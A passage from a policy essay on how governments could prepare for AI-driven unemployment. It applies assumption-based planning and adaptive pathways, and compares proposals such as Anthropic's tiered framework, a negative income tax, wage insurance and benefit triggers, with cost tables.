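A government that has promised augmentation may lose votes or public confidence if people learn that it is planning for mass unemployment. The rule should count this loss as a cost. In the example, the political cost would change the answer if it exceeded $4 billion when p is 5 percent, or $0.5 billion when p is 1.5 percent.

A minister may weigh the plan differently, because the embarrassment comes now and the shock may come under someone else. A minister with a one-in-four chance of still being in office might count only a quarter of the $5 billion saving, or $1.25 billion. Even slight political damage would then lead the minister to reject a plan that is good for the country.

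The political damage is a good reason to hold back if news of the plan would worsen the shock, as with a Greek default, or if a backlash would lose the government the parliamentary votes it needs to carry out the plan.

The embarrassment of having a contingency plan exposed may pass quickly. In August 2019, The Sunday Times published leaked British government papers from Operation Yellowhammer, which planned for leaving the EU without a deal. The papers described possible delays at ports and shortages of some fresh food. Ministers had been telling the public that Britain was ready, and in September Parliament forced them to release a version of the papers. Their party won a large majority in the December election. Voters had many other concerns, so the result doesn't prove that being seen to plan is harmless, but the government did survive the disclosure.

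Ministers can make a plan less alarming by treating it as routine, alongside plans for floods and power cuts. Wiltshire and Chang offer "alert, not alarmed" as possible wording for a government.

### Assumption-based planning for a retraining scheme

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the army's main assumption about its future enemy was ceasing to hold. Planners start with an existing plan and identify the assumptions it depends on. They don't have to agree on how likely those assumptions are to prove wrong, which makes the method useful in a government whose official view is that AI will augment workers.

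Rapid Reskill, the US grant scheme that retrains displaced workers for industries such as construction and energy, is a suitable test. The method has five steps.

1. List the assumptions. The scheme assumes that the chosen industries will keep hiring, that workers lose their jobs in layoffs, that six months is usually long enough to place them, and that they number in the thousands.
2. Find the assumptions that could fail and would take the plan down with them. If training takes eight months instead of six, the scheme costs more but still works. If the industries stop hiring, it doesn't.
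3. Choose a warning sign for each of these.
4. Act to keep the assumptions true where possible, for example by getting employers to commit to a number of openings before a course begins.
5. Prepare a fallback in case they fail anyway.

The table applies steps 2, 3 and 5 to three of the assumptions. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Warning sign | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
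| Construction, energy and similar industries keep hiring | A recession, or too many retrained workers chasing the same jobs | Fewer than half of trainees find work within six months | Subsidised jobs in schools and social care |
| Workers lose jobs in layoffs | Firms cut staff by not replacing leavers | Hiring of young people falls in exposed occupations while layoffs stay flat | Open the scheme to people with no recent job |
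| Displaced workers number in the thousands | AI replaces workers in many industries at once | The waiting list is longer than a year's places | Pay income support first and ration training |

The Labor Department reports that training a dislocated worker costs roughly $7,300. If 70 percent of trainees find work, each placement costs about $10,400. If only 35 percent do, it costs about $20,800, and paying an employer to hire someone may be a better use of the money.

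People can only list the assumptions they notice, so this method will miss some. British officials who believed the next serious pandemic would be influenza might not have thought to write that down. Departments should therefore ask outsiders to list some of the assumptions, preferably people who disagree with the official forecast.

### Adaptive pathways for income support

Adaptive pathways are a way to plan when to act, and the best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences. Its planners worked out how much sea-level rise each defence could withstand and how long the next one would take to build. They then set dates for decisions instead of building for one forecast, and they can bring those dates forward if the sea rises faster.

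A labour ministry could plan income support in the same way:

1. Set a goal, such as keeping most unemployed people from running out of benefits.
2. Find the limit of the current measure, the point at which it stops meeting the goal.
3. Estimate how long the next measure would take to introduce.
4. Start work on the next measure before conditions reach the limit, early enough to finish in time.
5. Check regularly whether the speed of change or the limit has moved.

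The switching point in step 4 is

switching point = limit − (monthly rise in unemployment × months needed for the next measure)

Suppose officials judge that ordinary benefits can cope with unemployment of up to 8 percent, and that the next measure is an income floor for people whose benefits run out. The table shows the unemployment rate at which officials would have to start work on the income floor.

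| Monthly rise in unemployment | If the income floor takes 12 months | If it takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.25 points | 5.0% | 7.25% |
| 0.5 points | 2.0% | 6.5% |

If unemployment rises half a point a month and preparation takes a year, the ministry has to start when unemployment is at 2 percent to be ready by 8 percent. The United States is already well above 2 percent, so waiting for a clear signal would mean acting too late. If Congress had already passed the law and states had already built the payment system, the remaining work might take three months, and the ministry could wait until unemployment reached 6.5 percent.

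A government that expects augmentation has good reason to prepare for its forecast to fail. A prepared government needs less warning, so it can keep its forecast for longer. It can also demand stronger evidence before it spends large sums, which means fewer false alarms.

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes a plan of roughly this kind for the United States. An "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The government would also pay everyone a small "digital dividend", which would grow if jobs stayed scarce. Most of the money would go to insurance and helping people find new work if AI raised unemployment only briefly, but spending would shift towards a guaranteed income if unemployment lasted.

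### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

By mid-2026, Americans had plenty of policy ideas, which Brookings described as "a soup, not a plan". The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) was more structured than most, linking measures to the unemployment rate.

At about 5 percent unemployment, the plan calls for investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that redeploy workers when they adopt AI. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically in every state and pay for basic needs when people run out of benefits or cannot find a first job. It would also support rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to all firms. Once unemployment exceeds historical peaks, it suggests income support that moves towards the same amount for everyone, and lists options such as a universal basic income and taxes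 on AI use. The plan puts better statistics, a government unit to track AI and modern benefit systems before all of these measures.

The proposal does not specify a number for its highest level of unemployment. A Gizmodo headline put it at 25 percent, roughly the American peak in 1933, but Associated Press' *Anthropic AI Disruptions* (2026) correctly calls it unspecified. The highest monthly rate since the Second World War was 14.8 percent, in April 2020. The difference between the two rates is about 17 million people, so the choice of peak matters a great deal to anyone trying to turn the proposal into law.

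Unemployment can take a long time to reach the 10 percent level. In the last long recession, it did so only in October 2009, almost two years after the recession began. Anthropic notes that existing triggers for longer benefits can take effect late, and wants to reform them. But Congress would need to pass that reform, and states would need to reprogram their computers, long before unemployment reached 10 percent.

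People who stop looking for work make the rate even less reliable. If 170 million Americans are in the labour force and 7.5 million of them are unemployed, the rate would reach 10 percent if another 9.5 million lost work and all kept looking. If half of those who lost work gave up looking, more than 17 million would have to lose work for the rate to reach 10 percent. Windfall Trust suggests that hiring and labour-force participation might be better measures. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, wages and labour's share of national income, but doesn't set thresholds.

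The investment accounts would help little in an early shock, as Anthropic admits. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 deposited today would be worth about $2,000 in ten years, equal to four weeks of the average unemployment benefit.

#### The company's interests

Anthropic would gain if governments paid to address job losses caused by its products. In its proposals, public money funds most of the help at 5 and 10 percent unemployment, while taxes on AI use are listed only as possible measures for the highest unemployment level. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies, which would spread the gains but also give millions of voters a reason to oppose anything that lowered those companies' share prices.

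Some of the company's proposals go against its own interests. It asks for reporting requirements on AI companies, including itself, and for limits on how fast AI displaces workers, even though such limits could cost it sales. It also says it is willing to pay its fair share, and Gizmodo reports that it pledged $350 million to work on solutions. Windfall Trust thinks sharing equity with the public when the company sells stock would help show whether the document is a credible commitment or "cheap talk".

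*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that plans of this kind cannot work, because the people affected usually have to force the powerful to accept a new social contract. That may be right about large transfers of wealth, but it is a weaker objection to repairing unemployment insurance, which legislators can do without the consent of AI companies.

### Google DeepMind's case for a negative income tax

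Google DeepMind has published two works titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. In one, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate 11 policies by their effects on welfare and people's agency, their feasibility, and how well they would last across different scenarios. The other, a research paper, uses an automated multi-agent system to assess 24 policies. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

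A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a set level:

payment = guarantee − (withdrawal rate × earnings)

With a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 40 percent, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone earning $20,000 gets $4,000, and payments stop at $30,000. A clerk whose pay falls from $50,000 to $20,000 gets the $4,000 without having to prove that AI was responsible, and a graduate who never finds a first job gets the full $12,000. Because payments depend on each person's income, no official has to decide that a crisis has begun.

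The drawback is the cost in normal times. If 50 million adults received an average of $6,000 a year, the policy would cost $300 billion a year before AI displaced anyone. A government that put the chance of rapid automation at 5 percent would not spend that much on preparation alone. It would need other reasons, such as reducing poverty. Whether the policy is "least regret" therefore depends largely on how much a government values those benefits.

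In a cheaper version, Congress could pass the formula with a very low guarantee, build a system that pays monthly, and raise the guarantee if joblessness lasted. The IRS has some experience with monthly payments, having paid a child benefit to the families of about 60 million children in 2021. But it mostly relied on old tax returns, which would not show that someone had lost a job last month.

The automated method's rankings depend on its criteria and models, and human experts should check both before anyone treats the result as settled. Google also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells AI and would probably pay some of the taxes that funded the scheme. The company itself has backed much more modest measures. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers* reports that Google endorsed eight bipartisan proposals to expand training and support workers, including one for better data.

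### Insurance and help that starts now

Robert Litan proposes a different approach in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, written for Brookings. He wants insurance to protect workers from disruption caused by AI, and he estimates what it would cost. He has worked on similar ideas for decades. In 2001, he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance for displaced workers. It would pay half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after they lost their jobs.

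Under those terms, a clerk who went from a $50,000 job to a $38,000 one would get $6,000 a year. Only workers who take a new job get the money, so the scheme encourages quick reemployment but gives nothing to people who can't find work. It would therefore help least in the shock people fear most, where many workers can't find jobs. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue, but notes that the Canadian and German evidence is less encouraging.

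Equitable Growth sets no threshold for enacting its five planks, because it wants policymakers to help workers today. That way, noticing a crisis late would not delay help. But a government confident that AI will augment workers would find this approach harder to accept than a conditional plan, because it would pay the full cost even if displacement never came.

The same organisation has studied why earlier help failed. Equitable Growth (2026) places Trade Adjustment Assistance in a long series of American programmes for particular groups, from farmers in the 1930s to coal miners and loggers affected by environmental rules. Manning recommends exploring scalable "automation adjustment assistance", which could become another programme for a particular group.

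The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors unemployment insurance, which already responds to many kinds of shock. However, Monroe notes that claimants generally must have earned enough over about 12 months to qualify.

Wiltshire and Chang consider Australia's jobseeker payment far too low for a period of mass unemployment. They suggest considering unemployment insurance linked to past pay, a shorter working week, individual accounts for retraining, and earlier access to retirement savings. They don't set thresholds or costs, so these options need more work before they become a plan. Australia already tried early access to retirement savings during the pandemic, when it let people withdraw up to A$20,000 each. People took out about A$36 billion in total. They got the money quickly but will have less in old age.

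The table compares the main designs. The costs use this section's examples and the average American unemployment benefit of $492 a week.

| Design | Trigger | Cost | Legal change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment insurance | High unemployment | About $12,800 per person for 26 extra weeks | New federal law and changes in each state | Misses people without enough recent earnings |
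| Investment accounts | None | $200 billion to give 200 million adults $1,000 each | New federal law | Too slow for an early shock |
| Negative income tax | A person's own low income | $300 billion a year before any shock | New federal law and monthly income data | Expensive if AI does augment workers |
| Wage insurance | A new job that pays less | $6,000 a year for the clerk | New federal law | Pays nothing to people without work |
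| AI insurance with a growing dividend | Displacement by AI, then lasting job scarcity | Low at first, higher if jobs stay scarce | A new benefit and probably a new tax | Someone must prove that AI caused the job loss |
| Early access to retirement savings | Looser hardship rules | Little now, more spending on pensions later | Changes to existing rules | Young people have saved very little |

### Telling automation from a recession

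A recession and a wave of automation may arrive together. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. Firms already cutting staff have a good opportunity to replace them with machines. A trigger that had to separate job losses caused by automation from those caused by the recession might therefore fail when people needed it.

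A government can start income support before anyone knows why people lost their jobs, but the cause matters later, when it has to decide whether to wait for those jobs to return.

Economic output can help officials tell a recession from automation, since output usually falls in a recession but could keep growing while AI replaces workers. Yet this test would have misled them after 2008. By 2011, US output had passed its earlier peak while unemployment was still about 9 percent, a combination that looks much like lasting automation. Unemployment then fell below 5 percent within about five years. A government that introduced permanent new taxes and benefits in 2011 would have mistaken a slow recovery for automation.

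American law contains the opposite mistake, because a rule for extending unemployment benefits is designed for a temporary rise in unemployment. Some states add weeks of benefits when the unemployment rate is at least 6.5 percent and at least 1.1 times the rate in the same period of either of the previous two years. If AI pushed unemployment to 10 percent and kept it there, by the third year the rate would have to reach 11 percent for the extra weeks to continue. Congress had to loosen the rule in 2010, when unemployment stayed high for too long.

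Triggers that fire earlier produce more false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm designed an early trigger that fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. It would have fired in the first half of 2008, more than a year before unemployment reached 10 percent. But it also fired in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed.

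The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger starts. If a false alarm gave 13 extra weeks of benefit to 500,000 people, it would cost about $3.2 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most people in a healthy job market find work before they need the extra weeks. A false alarm that stopped firms across the country from using AI to cut costs could do much more damage. Governments can therefore use sensitive triggers for benefits, but should ask for stronger evidence before they restrict firms or create permanent taxes.

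### When emergency measures should end

Temporary measures sometimes last for decades. In 1996, Congress created a one-year tax credit for employers who hired people from disadvantaged groups, then kept renewing it for nearly 30 years. Anthropic's proposed credits for firms that redeploy workers could also last long past their intended end, because the firms receiving them would lobby to keep them. Anthropic warns that such credits can prop up unproductive firms.

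Other emergency measures end on time, or too soon. The extra unemployment benefits that the United States paid during the pandemic ended in September 2021, and about half the states had left the programmes early. The monthly child payments lasted six months. If automation were permanent, support with a fixed end date could stop while people still needed it.

Linking the end of a programme to economic conditions avoids both errors. Extra weeks of benefit might begin when unemployment passes 6.5 percent and stop once it has stayed below 5.5 percent for six months. The gap between the thresholds prevents small changes in unemployment from switching the programme on and off. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early policy tools if demand for labour falls permanently, because they could tie income to employment just when society needs to loosen that link.

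Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, object to the whole approach. They say that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. Anthropic cites research that found longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work after 2008 and during the pandemic. Jobs were scarce for much of both periods, so the research supports paying longer benefits when unemployment is high. It gives less support for paying them after hiring has recovered, and a rule for ending them would address part of Solon and Gramm's objection.

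### Signs of a working plan

Outsiders can't see every private plan, but most of what makes a plan usable leaves a public trace. They could look for:

- a threshold in a named set of statistics, and a named person or body who must act when the figures cross it
- a law already in force that lets payments start without another vote
- money that grows with the number of claims
- a published rehearsal in which benefit offices handled, say, three times their usual claims, including what went wrong
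- a budget or programme that officials changed because it failed a test
- a rule for ending each measure, and another for what replaces it if the jobs do not come back
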